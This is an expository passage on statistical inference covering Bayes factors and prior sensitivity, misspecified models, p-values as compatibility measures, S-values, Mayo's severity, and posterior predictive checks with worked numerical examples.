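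The verdict depends on the prior. With equal priors, a posterior of 0.0001 for the background-only hypothesis requires a Bayes factor of 9,999 against it. For a physicist who was initially 99% sure that there was only background, the same data would give a posterior of 0.0098, which counts as evidence but not as a discovery. The threshold for discovery is also a choice. *Discovering neutrinoless double-beta decay in the era of precision neutrino cosmology* (2022) requires posterior odds of only 10 to 1, about a thousandth of what Caldwell and Kröninger require.

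The set of models is complete only by assumption. Caldwell and Kröninger allow the amount of background to vary, but they say in a footnote that they ignore unknown background sources. If an unsuspected impurity emitted radiation near 2,039 keV, it would produce a peak where the decay would. The posterior probability of the background-only model could then fall below 0.0001 even if the decay doesn't exist.

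### How the width of a prior changes the Bayes factor

The range of the prior for S also matters. Suppose we look only at a narrow window around the peak, where we expect 1 background event, and the detectors record 5. The p-value for the background-only model is 0.0037. The table shows the Bayes factor for a signal when the prior for S is flat from zero to various maximums.

| Largest signal allowed (events) | Bayes factor for a signal | Posterior for background only, equal priors |
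|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The Bayes factor falls because P(D | signal) averages over all the signals the prior allows. A signal of 500 events would almost never produce a count of 5, so including such signals lowers the average. Once the range covers every signal that could plausibly explain the data, doubling the range halves the Bayes factor. This effect also causes Lindley's paradox, and more data would not remove it. The estimated signal, by contrast, is about 5 events in every row.

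Bayesians consider this dependence reasonable, because a hypothesis that allows anything from 0 to 1,000 events makes a vague prediction. But the range and the prior probability of a signal have to be chosen together, as Caldwell and Kröninger recognized. Suppose an analyst raises the maximum from 10 to 100 events because signals of 10 to 100 events now also seem possible, without becoming less confident in the smaller ones. The prior odds of a signal should then rise from 1:1 to 10:1, which makes the posterior odds about 33:1, almost the same as the original 31:1. The changes in the table are so large because the prior odds stay at 1:1 in every row. Many analysts also keep the prior odds at 1:1, because equal priors look neutral.

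Kass and Raftery recommend checking how much the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors. Caldwell and Kröninger did this for the limit they could set on the half-life if they saw no signal. A prior that favored weak signals raised the limit by about 10%, and one that peaked near an earlier, disputed claim of detection halved it. If a conclusion changes this much, readers at least know that the data aren't yet enough to settle the question.

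The usual guarantee for posterior probabilities also assumes the right prior. If hypotheses came from the analyst's prior distribution, 99% of those with a posterior of 0.99 would be true. According to *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025), whenever the prior is wrong, some false hypotheses often receive high posterior probabilities.

### When every model on the list is false

Statisticians call a set of models M-closed if it includes the true model and M-open if it doesn't, although some reserve "M-open" for cases in which nobody could write the true model down. Most sets in science are probably M-open. Lindley would object to this wording because he thinks it is "unsound to refer to the true model". For him, a model expresses a person's beliefs about the world. But even on his view, people can leave out a possibility they would have taken seriously if they had thought of it.

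We can work out what happens to the posterior in that case. Let g be the true distribution of each observation and f₁ and f₂ the distributions under two false models with no adjustable parameters. The standard measure of how far a model f is from the truth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(g, f) = Σ g(x) log [g(x) / f(x)]

with the sum over all possible values of x. The logarithm of the Bayes factor for f₁ over f₂ is a sum of terms log [f₁(x) / f₂(x)], one for each independent observation. The average value of each term is D(g, f₂) − D(g, f₁), so with enough data, the posterior probability of the closer model approaches 1. Robert Berk proved a similar result in 1966 for the parameters of a single false model. As Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains, the posterior settles on the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth, and collecting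 more data generally doesn't cure the error.

A posterior near 1 may therefore mean only that a model is the best of several bad ones. The spread of the posterior does not show whether the model is false. *Comparing Misspecified Models with Big Data* (2025) points out that the standard large-sample formula for this spread is the same for true and false models. For example, if an experimenter sets the error bars to 80% of their correct size, a 95% posterior interval for the mean under a flat prior contains the true value only 88% of the time, however many measurements there are.

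The problem is worse when two models are about equally wrong. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, consider a fair coin and two false models, one with a 0.4 chance of heads and the other with 0.6. The models are equally far from the truth, but their posteriors do not settle at one half each. Every head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. The gap between the numbers of heads and tails tends to grow like the square root of the number of tosses, so the odds become extreme, and chance determines which model they favor. One of the models has a posterior above 0.99 in about 73% of data sets after 1,000 tosses, and in 99% after a million.

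Even when one model is closer to the truth, the worse model can have a posterior near 1 in large samples. Yang and Zhu replace 0.4 with 0.42, which is closer to the true value of one half than 0.6 is. After 1,000 tosses, the log odds in favor of 0.42 average 7.4, but their standard deviation is 11.5, and the worse model has a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8% of data sets. The average grows in proportion to the number of tosses and the standard deviation only as its square root, so the better model's posterior eventually approaches 1. But at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses, the worse model's posterior exceeds 0.99 in more than 1% of data sets.

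Yang and Zhu were trying to explain a problem with the Bayesian methods researchers use to infer evolutionary trees from DNA. The posterior probabilities are so often 100% that many papers report only the lower ones. Yet different assumptions about how DNA evolves can give conflicting trees from the same data, each with very strong support. In one of their simulations, the true tree was among the candidates, but the model of DNA evolution was slightly wrong. With sequences of 10,000 sites, the analysis rejected the true tree at the 1% level in 25% of data sets.

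### Bayesian replies and repairs

Yang and Zhu mention the possible defense that this is "user error", because Bayes' theorem gave the right answer assuming one of the models was true. The mathematics is correct, but they reply that a method shouldn't be so sensitive to the assumed model, especially since biologists have spent decades improving these models.

The most direct way to handle a list of models that may all be bad is to add a catch-all model. Suppose a coin lands heads 515 times in 1,000 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin. If the only two models are that the chance of heads is 0.4 or 0.6, with equal prior probabilities, the posterior odds in favor of 0.6 are about 190,000 to 1. Now take a prior probability of 0.001 from those two models and give it to a third, in which every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The third model's posterior probability is 0.995,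 so a small prior probability on a catch-all model can be enough to prevent a very bad conclusion.

This works well for coins because independent tosses with a constant chance of heads have only one unknown, and we can spread a prior over it. We can't do the same for every background source that physicists might have overlooked, because P(D | something else) has no definite value until someone describes the "something else". For evolutionary trees, the equivalent repair is to include trees in which several species split off at once. Yang and Zhu object that such trees may be biologically implausible and that the posterior becomes extremely sensitive to the prior on these trees.

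Jewson reviews other repairs. An analyst can try several similar models and see whether the conclusion changes, although formal versions of this sensitivity analysis are rare. The analyst can also reduce the data's influence by raising the likelihood to a power below 1. With a power of 0.1, the posterior probability after 515 heads that the coin's chance of heads is 0.6 rather than 0.4 is 0.77. That is more sensible, but the analyst has to choose the power, and with 100 times as many tosses the posteriors would typically be as extreme as they were without it.

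Much of the recent work aims for good predictions rather than trying to find the true model. In stacking, the analyst weights the models so that their mixture best predicts each observation from the others. For the 515 heads, stacking gives a weight of 0.575 to the model with a 0.6 probability of heads and 0.425 to the model with a 0.4 probability, so the mixture predicts heads with probability 0.515. Weighting the two models by their posterior probabilities gives a prediction of 0.6. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) recommends stacking when a language model writes the candidate models, since there is no reason to expect the true one to be among them. In simulations in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026), stacked predictions were more variable when the true model was missing from the candidates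 than when it was included, but otherwise about as good. This was a fairly easy test, because the candidates belonged to the same family as the true model.

Choosing a model by its Bayes factor can also hurt predictions when the list does contain a model with the right structure. In *To select or not to select*, Riha and colleagues (2026) simulated data with effects of various sizes and compared several strategies. One strategy kept the effect in the model only if the Bayes factor in its favor was above 6. It was particularly prone to large losses because it effectively puts extra prior probability on an effect of zero. Over the range they considered, always keeping the effect gave the best predictions on average.

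These results matter less to someone who wants to know whether an effect exists. A stacking weight of 0.575 is not the probability that the coin's chance of heads is 0.6, so stacking doesn't measure how credible a model is, which is what Jeffreys wanted to know.

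## The case for p-values as measures of fit, with no probability of truth attached

Some statisticians see a p-value as a description of how well one model fits one set of data, so they don't consider it a defect that a p-value isn't the probability that the model is true. It shows where the observed discrepancy falls in the distribution of discrepancies that the model predicts. An analyst can calculate it without a rival model or a prior, and can report it without claiming that the model is true, false or probable.

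Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician who has defended this view at length, traces it from Pearson's chi-square paper through Fisher to Cox. In 1935 Fisher asked which values for the diminishing return on phosphate fertilizer were "compatible" with the measured crop yields, and noted that some would be negative. In 1977 Cox pointed out that early in the development of a model, the hypothesis under test may be the only one anybody has formulated. There are then no other likelihoods to compare it with, which bears on the likelihood principle.

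In *To P or not to P*, Lew (2013) writes that Fisher took a small p-value to mean that either something unusual has happened or the hypothesis is false. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, give a third possible explanation, that the basis of the test is flawed, often because the experimenter has underestimated the errors. The p-value doesn't show which of these explanations is right or give the probability of any of them.

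### Compatibility and support

Greenland calls a p-value a measure of compatibility, meaning only how close the data are to what the model predicts. He thinks a p-value can't establish the stronger claim that the data support the model, because many models that contradict one another can be equally close to the same data.

His example is a randomized trial that finds no difference between the treated groups. The result fits perfectly with a model in which the treatment has no effect, and just as well with one in which the treatment works and somebody altered the records to hide it. Readers who take the trial as support for "no effect" have ruled out the second model by assuming that the investigators were honest and competent. That assumption may be reasonable, but the p-value doesn't support it.

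Small p-values have the same limitation. Greenland (2019), in *Valid P-Values Behave Exactly as They Should*, imagines an experiment with a reported p-value of 0.004. Readers then learn that the experimenter had intended to get p below 0.005, if necessary by reassigning or excluding subjects after randomization. The result is now evidence only against the combined assumption that there was no effect and that the experimenter acted honestly.

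If a single coin toss lands heads, the two-sided p-value for a fair coin is 1, but nobody would say that one toss supports fairness. Yet one toss can count heavily against a hypothesis. Most people would consider the claim that a coin's chance of heads is at most one in a billion refuted if it landed heads. Greenland concludes that refutation, unlike support, does not logically require an alternative, since rejecting a model only removes it from the list of possibilities.

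A Bayesian would dispute this, since most people readily dismiss the one-in-a-billion coin only because they know about ordinary coins. Getting 15 heads in 20 tosses can even raise the probability that the coin is fair, if the only listed alternative fits the tosses worse. But a low p-value can still prompt people to look for alternatives that nobody had listed.

Lew instead connects p-values to support by treating a p-value as a label for a likelihood function. In a t-test that compares two groups of ten, a two-sided p-value of 0.01 supports a true difference of 1.5 standard deviations about 17 times as strongly as no difference, and a difference of 2 standard deviations only about six times as strongly. Calculating these ratios requires the sample size and a set of alternatives as well as the p-value. Here the alternatives are differences of various sizes between normal distributions, so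 they don't include altered records.

### Divergence p-values and decision p-values

Statisticians define p-values in two ways, and Greenland argues that many criticisms of p-values as evidence apply to only one of them.

A divergence p-value is the usual tail area Pearson defined, the probability under the model that the distance between data and predictions is at least as large as the one observed. It describes a single dataset.

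A decision p-value comes from the theory of tests that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, Karl Pearson's son, published in 1933. The analyst first sets α, the highest acceptable probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, and then chooses a set of results R(α) that will lead to rejection. Among the rules that respect α, the analyst looks for the one with the most power, which is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when a specified alternative is true. The rule should also never be less likely than α to reject a false hypothesis. The p-value is the strictest α at which the observed data would still lead to rejection:

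p = the smallest α for which the data are in R(α)

In 20 tosses, a one-sided rule with α = 0.0207 rejects fairness at 15 or more heads, while any stricter rule requires at least 16. The decision p-value for 15 heads is therefore 0.0207, the same as the divergence p-value. The two definitions agree in most simple problems, and Greenland called them mathematically equivalent in *Valid P-Values Behave Exactly as They Should*. By 2023 he had changed his mind, because they can give different numbers when a hypothesis covers a range of values.

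A p-value and an error rate serve different purposes, even when they have the same value. In a passage Lew quotes, Neyman and Pearson wrote that no test based on probability can by itself provide valuable evidence about whether a particular hypothesis is true. They wanted rules that would not mislead people too often in the long run. α is the error rate of such a rule, and the analyst has to set it before seeing the data. A p-value depends on the data, so it is not an error rate.

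Suppose an analyst tries several regression models, keeps one, and reports its p-values as if there had been no search. The rule "reject if p is at most 0.05" may then reject true hypotheses much more than 5% of the time. Greenland argues that a divergence p-value still describes the distance between the data and the chosen model, relative to the noise the model assumes. This is true, but the description is less useful because the reader no longer knows how often the whole procedure, including the search, would produce a distance this large.

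### S-values

Smaller p-values mean worse fits, and equal differences between p-values don't represent equal differences in evidence. Greenland therefore recommends converting a p-value into an S-value:

s = −log₂(p)

The S-value measures information against the model in bits. A result with an S-value of 4 bits is as surprising under the model as four heads in four tosses of a fair coin. A p-value of 0.05 is only slightly more surprising, at 4.3 bits. Pearson's 26,306 throws of twelve dice gave about 16 bits against fair dice. The 15 heads in 20 tosses give 4.6 bits against a fair coin in a two-sided test and 5.6 in a one-sided test, because halving a p-value adds one bit.

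Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, compares two falls of 0.03 in the p-value. A fall from 0.04 to 0.01 adds 2 bits of refutational information, while a fall from 0.94 to 0.91 adds only about 0.05 bits.

Greenland applies S-values to a study that compared infants given ibuprofen with infants given only acetaminophen. The estimated rate of kidney problems was 1.84 times as high in the ibuprofen group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 5.19. The study's abstract concluded that the rates "were not different". The table shows how well the data fit various hypotheses about the true ratio.

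| Hypothesized ratio of rates | p-value | S-value (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.001 | 9.8 |
| 1 (no difference) | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 9.6 |

The data contain less information against a doubling of the rate than against no difference, and not much against a fivefold increase. Greenland concludes that the study had too little information to be useful for judging whether ibuprofen is safe for the kidneys. The p-values in the middle column lead to the same conclusion, so most of the improvement comes from testing several hypotheses instead of one.

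Because S-values can exceed 1, people are less likely to mistake them for posterior probabilities. S-values also make it obvious how little information a p-value of 0.05 contains. Greenland thinks this answers the criticism that p-values overstate evidence, because the overstatement comes from how people interpret them. But an S-value contains the same information as the p-value, so it depends on the same error bars and stopping rule. A large S-value doesn't show which assumption failed, and S-values can't replace priors and rival models.

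Greenland notes that the information from independent tests adds up. But the total S-value has to be judged against the number of tests, because the S-value for a true model averages 1.44 bits, not zero. Ten tests of a true model therefore give about 14.4 bits on average. A total of 14.4 bits from ten tests has a p-value of 0.46, while 14.4 bits from a single test would have a p-value of about 1 in 20,000.

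### Severity

Mayo also rejects probabilities of hypotheses, but she wants tests to do more than describe the data. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2018 book, *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, she thinks statistical inference doesn't need such probabilities and that good long-run performance is not enough to justify it.

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, say that a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced worse agreement if the claim were false. They compare this to a hard exam. If students who haven't mastered the material almost never get a very high score, such a score is good evidence that a student has mastered it.

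They work through an example with 100 independent measurements from a normal distribution. Its mean μ is unknown and its standard deviation is 2, so the standard error of the average is 2/√100 = 0.2. The hypothesis under test is that μ is at most 12. Suppose the average turns out to be 12.6, three standard errors above 12. The one-sided p-value is 0.0013, which is good evidence that μ is above 12, but we may want to know whether it is above 12.2. If it isn't, the value of μ most likely to produce a high average is 12.2 itself. The severity of the claim is therefore the probability of a lower average than 12.6 when μ = 12.2:

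SEV(μ > 12.2) = P(average < 12.6 | μ = 12.2) = P(Z < (12.6 − 12.2)/0.2) = P(Z < 2) = 0.977

where Z has a standard normal distribution. The severity is 0.69 for the claim that μ is above 12.5 and 0.31 for the claim that it is above 12.7. The measurements are good evidence of a small excess over 12 but not of a large one.

Now suppose the average is 12.3. The p-value is 0.067, and someone concludes that μ is at most 12.1. If μ were 12.1, the average would be above 12.3 only 16% of the time, so this claim has a severity of 0.16. The claim that μ is at most 12.63 has a severity of 0.95. In the ibuprofen study, the claim that ibuprofen no more than doubles the rate of kidney problems has a severity of 0.56, so the study's reassuring conclusion is also poorly supported by Mayo's method.

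Severity also shows why equal p-values can mean different things in small and large studies. An average 1.96 standard errors above 12 has a one-sided p-value of 0.025 at any sample size. But the severity of the claim that μ is above 12.2 is 0.93 with 25 measurements, 0.83 with 100 and 0.48 with 400. (Mayo and Spanos print almost the same figures for the claim that μ is above 12.1, apparently by mistake.) *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) also prefers severity to confidence intervals because severity assesses each hypothesis separately, whereas an interval treats all the values inside it alike.

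With a flat prior for μ, the posterior probability that μ is above 12.2 is also 0.977 when the average is 12.6. Mayo and Spanos would not accept this as the meaning of severity, which for them measures "how well probed" a claim is. The difference matters when investigators select their results. Mayo and Cox describe someone who runs 20 independent tests and reports only the smallest p-value, about 0.05. Even if no effect is real, at least one of the 20 p-values will be that small 64% of the time, so the claim to have found an effect has not passed a severe test. A posterior probability calculated from the reported data and a flat prior would not change when we learned about the other 19 tests.

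*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* objects that severity doesn't converge as the sample grows unless the threshold for high severity changes too. For example, if μ is exactly 12.2, the claim that it is above 12.2 is false, but the claim's severity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, however many measurements there are. Someone using a fixed threshold of 0.95 would therefore endorse the false claim in 5% of experiments of any size.

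Severity also depends on the model. In the example above, if the standard deviation were 2.5 instead of 2, the severity would fall from 0.977 to 0.945. *Error and Inference* (2011), a critical review of a book to which Mayo, Cox and Spanos contributed, objects that their approach requires the belief that a given model can be exactly true, although they criticize Bayesians for subjective priors. Mayo and Spanos think that analysts can test a model's assumptions and rely on a model that survives stringent tests. They accept that a test may show that the measurements are not independent without showing how they depend on one another.

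### Can a possible result be incompatible with a model?

Alessandro Rovetta (2025) shares Greenland's approach but has doubts about its vocabulary. *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* distinguishes the "model domain", where all the assumptions are true by stipulation, from the "real domain", where they may be false. Within the model domain, any result the model allows is fully compatible with it. For example, a fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts, but the model allows it. Complete incompatibility would require an infinite S-value. Analysts therefore judge whether the data conflict with the model from outside it, using what they know about the source of the data and the consequences of mistakes.

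In 2025 Rovetta still allowed analysts to speak of degrees of incompatibility in the real domain, but in 2026 he recommended speaking only of degrees of compatibility. One reason was that some writers had begun to call values inside a 95% interval compatible and those outside it incompatible, which just renames "non-significant" and "significant".

Rovetta also withdrew his earlier statement that S-values measure information against a model. He now says that they measure information against the model's acceptability for a particular purpose, which depends on the consequences of error. No number of bits is therefore enough for every purpose. With a metal detector, for example, missing a gun is much worse than searching an innocent person, so even weak evidence may justify a search.

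Rovetta is right that analysts need to consider consequences, and Greenland agrees. Rovetta is less convincing when he argues that an S-value can't be evidence against the model itself because its calculation assumes that the model is true. Mathematicians often assume that a statement is true in order to refute it. A statistician who does the same with a model rarely reaches a contradiction, but can still find some degree of evidence against it. A false model can also be acceptable, just as a city map that ignores the curvature of the earth is acceptable for finding a street.

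### Deciding what to believe

The most serious objection to treating p-values as descriptions is that people eventually have to decide what to believe. A doctor who learns that a trial gave 4 bits of information against "no effect" still has to decide whether the drug works well enough to prescribe.

Greenland replies that a decision requires more information than any p-value provides. He compares a p-value to an applicant's percentile on a college admissions exam, which the college considers along with interviews, recommendations and the number of places available. Similarly, deciding about a model requires knowing the consequences of errors and having some idea of which assumptions are safe. Researchers who report a study usually don't have this information, and the same error may have different consequences for their readers. Rovetta adds that later reviewers can combine clear descriptions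 from many studies, while premature conclusions from single studies waste resources and can harm patients.

These are good reasons for researchers to leave the decision out of their papers, but they don't explain how to make it. Rovetta gives the example of a bet that pays $100 if a coin favors heads. He suggests that three heads in three tosses might be enough to accept if the bettor would otherwise lose $5. If the loss would be $100, he suggests at least five heads in five tosses. But someone who wants to come out ahead on average should accept the first bet if the probability that the coin favors heads is above 5/105, or 4.8%, and the second if it is above one half. The number of heads this takes depends on the prior. Suppose the only alternative to a fair coin is one with two heads, so each head tossed doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed. A bettor who initially gives the two-headed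 coin a 1% chance needs three heads for the first bet and seven for the second. One who gives it a 0.1% chance needs six for the first and ten for the second.

Rovetta partly concedes the point. He says analysts already make a prior judgment when they choose a model's assumptions, and he regards Bayesian methods as an extension of frequentist ones. But he warns that strong priors can largely determine the conclusion, and that experts may base them on a literature distorted by selective publication.

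Mayo and Cox think that scientists can learn what to believe by combining the results of many tests, without giving any theory a probability. In one of their examples, some rivals to general relativity predicted that the equivalence principle would break down for massive bodies such as the earth and moon, while general relativity predicted that it would not. From 1969 to 1975, physicists measured how long signals took to travel to the moon and back, and found no sign of a breakdown. The measurements were sensitive enough for this to be good evidence for general relativity's prediction, though not for the whole theory. This reasoning suits scientists who can postpone a verdict and run another test, but it is less helpful to the bettor or the doctor, who may have to act without one.

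## The case for using tail areas to check Bayesian models

Some Bayesians fit a model with Bayes' theorem, which gives posterior probabilities for its parameters, and then use tail areas (p-values) to find where the model's predictions differ from the data. They don't calculate how probable the model is, because they assume from the start that it is false.

George Box recommended this combination in 1980, with tail areas based on the prior. In 1984 Donald Rubin developed an idea of Irwin Guttman's into a version based on the posterior. *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) extended Rubin's version to discrepancy variables that depend on unknown parameters. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) defend the philosophy behind the combination in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. They think good Bayesian statisticians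 propose a model, work out what it predicts, and revise it when the predictions fail. They complain that the rival view, on which Bayesians only update the probabilities of hypotheses, has encouraged researchers to compare models without checking them, even though the best of the models compared may still be bad.

A false model can still be good enough for its purpose. Gelman and colleagues give the example of a regression model of US elections built to estimate the advantage of incumbency. The incumbent party's candidate lost in 12.6% of the elections, but that share was between 13.0% and 14.3% in 95% of the data sets simulated from the fitted model. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference. But Gelman and colleagues saw no reason to stop using the model, because an error of about one percentage point hardly affects the estimated advantage.

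### How the checks work

Both kinds of check compare the real data D with replicated data sets, which the analyst simulates from the model. Write D′ for a replicated data set. A prior predictive check has four steps:

1. Draw a value of the parameter θ from its prior distribution.
2. Simulate a data set D′ from the model with that value of θ.
3. Calculate the discrepancy variable R for D′.
4. Repeat many times, and find the share of replicated data sets for which R is at least as large as for the real data.

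That share estimates the prior predictive p-value,

p(prior) = ∫ P(R(D′) ≥ R(D) | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ

A posterior predictive check differs only in the first step, where the analyst draws θ from the posterior:

p(posterior) = ∫ P(R(D′) ≥ R(D) | θ, M) P(θ | D, M) dθ

If R depends on both θ and the data, the analyst compares R(D′, θ) with R(D, θ) for each draw of θ. Anyone who has fitted a Bayesian model by simulation already has these draws, so the check takes little extra work.

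The prior and posterior checks correspond to different repetitions of the experiment. In the prior check, both the parameter and the data are new each time. In the posterior check, the data are new but the parameter keeps the same unknown value.

Gelman and colleagues show how much this can matter with an imagined set of 100 measurements from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The prior for the mean is flat from −100,000 to 100,000. The measurements average 5.1 and the largest absolute value is 8.1, and the analyst wants to know whether 8.1 is too large for a normal distribution. In the posterior predictive check, 15% of replicated data sets have a larger maximum absolute value, so 8.1 is unremarkable. In the prior predictive check, nearly all replicated data sets have a larger one, because most means drawn from that prior are tens of thousands of units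 from zero. The p-value is therefore close to 1, but this reflects the width of the prior, not the presence or absence of outliers. If the flat prior had no limits, the analyst couldn't draw from it and the prior check would be impossible.

The analyst must also decide what stays fixed in the replications. In a comment printed with the 1996 article, Rubin describes an experimenter who keeps sampling until a t statistic exceeds 2.5 and stops at 2.51. That result is ordinary if the replications follow the same stopping rule, but extreme if they use a fixed sample size. The check therefore depends on the stopping rule, even though the posterior for θ does not.

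### Death rates among insured people

In one of their real examples, Gelman and colleagues model deaths among people aged 35 to 64 who held a certain insurance policy. The data give the number insured and the number who died at each age. The model assumes that deaths follow Poisson distributions and that the death rate rises increasingly fast with age. The prior treats all curves of this shape as equally likely.

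Gelman and colleagues drew curves from the posterior and simulated a new set of deaths from each one. They then found the smallest chi-square among the permitted curves for the real data and for each simulated set. It was 29.3 for the real data and averaged 21.1 for the simulated sets, and the posterior predictive p-value was 10%. When they instead measured chi-square from each drawn curve, the p-value was 6.3%.

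Neither value is small enough to cause much alarm, but a graph was more informative. At the oldest ages, most of the simulated death rates were higher than the real ones. In the real data, 16 of 853 people died at age 61, but only 6 of 693 at age 63. Gelman and colleagues suggest that the company had probably screened out some older people in poor health, so death rates among its customers didn't accelerate as they do in the general population. They could therefore see which part of the model to reconsider. They recommend making such graphs whenever possible, with the p-value as a supplement.

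### Using the data twice

A posterior predictive check compares a model with the same data used to fit it. David Draper, another commentator on the article, showed the effect of this reuse with the insurance data. He fitted a similar model to every age except 63 and predicted the number of deaths at 63. The most probable number was about 27 times as probable as the six that occurred. When he included age 63 in the fit, the ratio fell to about 9, because the six deaths had lowered the fitted curve at that age.

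In an extreme case, the p-value can't respond to the data at all. Suppose n independent measurements come from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known standard deviation σ. The prior for θ is flat, and R is the sample mean. Let ȳ be the observed sample mean and ȳ′ the mean of a replicated data set. Then

- the posterior for θ is normal with mean ȳ and variance σ²/n;
- given θ, ȳ′ is normal with mean θ and variance σ²/n;
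- averaged over the posterior, ȳ′ is therefore normal with mean ȳ and variance 2σ²/n.

This last distribution is symmetric around ȳ, so the p-value P(ȳ′ ≥ ȳ | D) is exactly 0.5 whether the measurements average 3 or 3 million. Fitting the model centers its predictions on the observed mean, so this check cannot detect a discrepancy between the two.

Something similar happens with many other discrepancy variables. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005) show in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* that if the model is true and R measures the distance between θ and its usual estimate from the data, the posterior predictive p-value approaches 0.5 in large samples.

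Statisticians disagree about whether to call this a double use of the data. In a blog post, Gelman says it is not, because the p-value is a posterior probability and the calculation conditions on the data only once. Greenland replies, in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, that the data appear twice in the formula, once in the posterior and once in R(D). He compares this with testing a classifier on the cases used to build it, which exaggerates its accuracy. Both descriptions of the formula are correct. The practical question is how far the double appearance moves p-values from a flat distribution.

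### Meng's bound

Meng's *Posterior Predictive p-Values* (1994) answers part of this question. It shows that if the model is true and θ is drawn from its prior, the chance of a posterior predictive p-value at or below α is at most 2α. A p-value of 0.05 or less therefore occurs at most 10% of the time.

The proof is short. Let u be the p-value we would calculate if we knew θ. It has a flat distribution, and the posterior predictive p-value p is the average of u given the data. Take any α up to one half, and let h(x) be 2α − x when x is below 2α and zero otherwise. The graph of h is a falling line that bends to become level, so h of an average is never more than the average of h (this is Jensen's inequality). The mean of h(p) is therefore at most the mean of h(u), which is the area of a triangle with base and height 2α, or 2α². But h(p) is at least α whenever p is at most α, so the mean of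 h(p) is at least α × P(p ≤ α). Hence

α × P(p ≤ α) ≤ 2α², and so P(p ≤ α) ≤ 2α

An analyst who wants a guaranteed error rate can double the p-value, but the guarantee holds only on average over the prior, not for every value of θ.

In practice the error is usually in the other direction. Averaging u over the posterior pulls p toward the middle of its range, and Gelman reports that in almost every example he has seen, the chance of a p-value below α is less than α. The check then raises fewer false alarms than its p-values suggest, but it can also miss real faults. Gelman and colleagues consider a linear model with 250 data points and 200 fitted parameters, whose best fit has a chi-square of 80 when 50 is expected. The standard test, which corrects for the fitted parameters, gives a p-value of about 0.004. Measuring chi-square from parameter values drawn from the posterior instead gives about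 0.16. They defend the larger value because the excess of 30 is small for 250 data points and may not affect practical conclusions.

### Must the p-value have a flat distribution?

Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman, also commenting on the 1996 article, were surprised by one of its examples. A model that treated infants' movement, crying and fear as unrelated had a posterior predictive p-value of 0.058, which Gelman and colleagues called typical of a "clearly inadequate" model. The example raises the question of how small such a p-value has to be before we should worry.

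Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, think there is no good way to judge how surprising a p-value is unless p-values are at least approximately uniformly distributed when the model is true. Otherwise 0.05 might be a common result in one problem and almost impossible in another. Uniformity is usually a frequentist requirement, but Bayarri and Berger point out that it should satisfy Bayesians too, since a p-value that is uniform for every θ is also uniform when averaged over any proper prior.

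One of their examples, from Meng, shows what can go wrong. The model is a normal distribution with a mean of zero and an unknown standard deviation, and R is the distance of the sample mean from zero. Suppose four measurements are 99, 100, 100 and 101. They are obviously not scattered around zero, but the model can fit them only if the standard deviation is about 100, and then an average of 100 isn't very surprising. With the usual noninformative prior, the posterior predictive p-value is 0.116, and it can never be lower for four measurements, however far they are from zero and however close together.

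Bayarri and Berger propose a partial posterior predictive p-value, which removes the contribution of R to the fit. If r is the observed value of R, they replace the posterior with

P(θ | D without r) ∝ P(D | θ) P(θ) / P(r | θ)

and then calculate the tail area as before. In the example, this estimates the standard deviation only from the scatter of the four measurements around their own average. The p-value falls from 0.116 to about 0.00000015, the same as in an ordinary t-test. In a companion article, *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models* (2000), Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura showed that partial posterior p-values become flat in large samples, while posterior predictive ones can stay too close to 0.5. The drawback is that the analyst needs P(r | θ), which often has no simple formula for a complicated model.

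An analyst using posterior predictive checks could also solve this problem by choosing a better R. If R is the distance of the average from zero divided by the scatter of the measurements, its distribution under the model doesn't depend on the standard deviation. The posterior predictive p-value then has an exactly flat distribution under the model and agrees with the t-test. But the analyst would have to notice that fitting the model can hide the fault.

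Covington and Miller (2025) call posterior predictive checks the most common way to criticize Bayesian models, but say that the p-values from these checks are not valid because they aren't uniformly distributed.

### Gelman's reply

Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, argues that a posterior predictive p-value doesn't need to have a flat distribution when the model is true. He proposes the name "u-value" for any number calculated from the data that does have this property, which posterior predictive p-values usually lack. A p-value of 0.4 means that, if we believe the model, there is a 40% chance that tomorrow's R will exceed today's. He compares the difference between p-values and u-values to the difference between Bayesian posterior intervals and confidence intervals.

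His first example is a single measurement y with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The prior for the mean is normal, centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 100. If y is 500, it is five standard deviations from what the prior predicts, and the u-value is 0.0000003. The posterior predictive p-value is 0.486.

Gelman prefers the p-value here. The posterior for the mean is centered on 499.95 with a standard deviation of about 1, which is a sensible conclusion from a measurement of 500. This posterior would be almost the same for any prior standard deviation from 50 to 5,000, but over that range the u-value rises from about 10⁻²³ to 0.46. He doesn't want a measure of fit to depend so heavily on a part of the model that has almost no effect on the conclusions.

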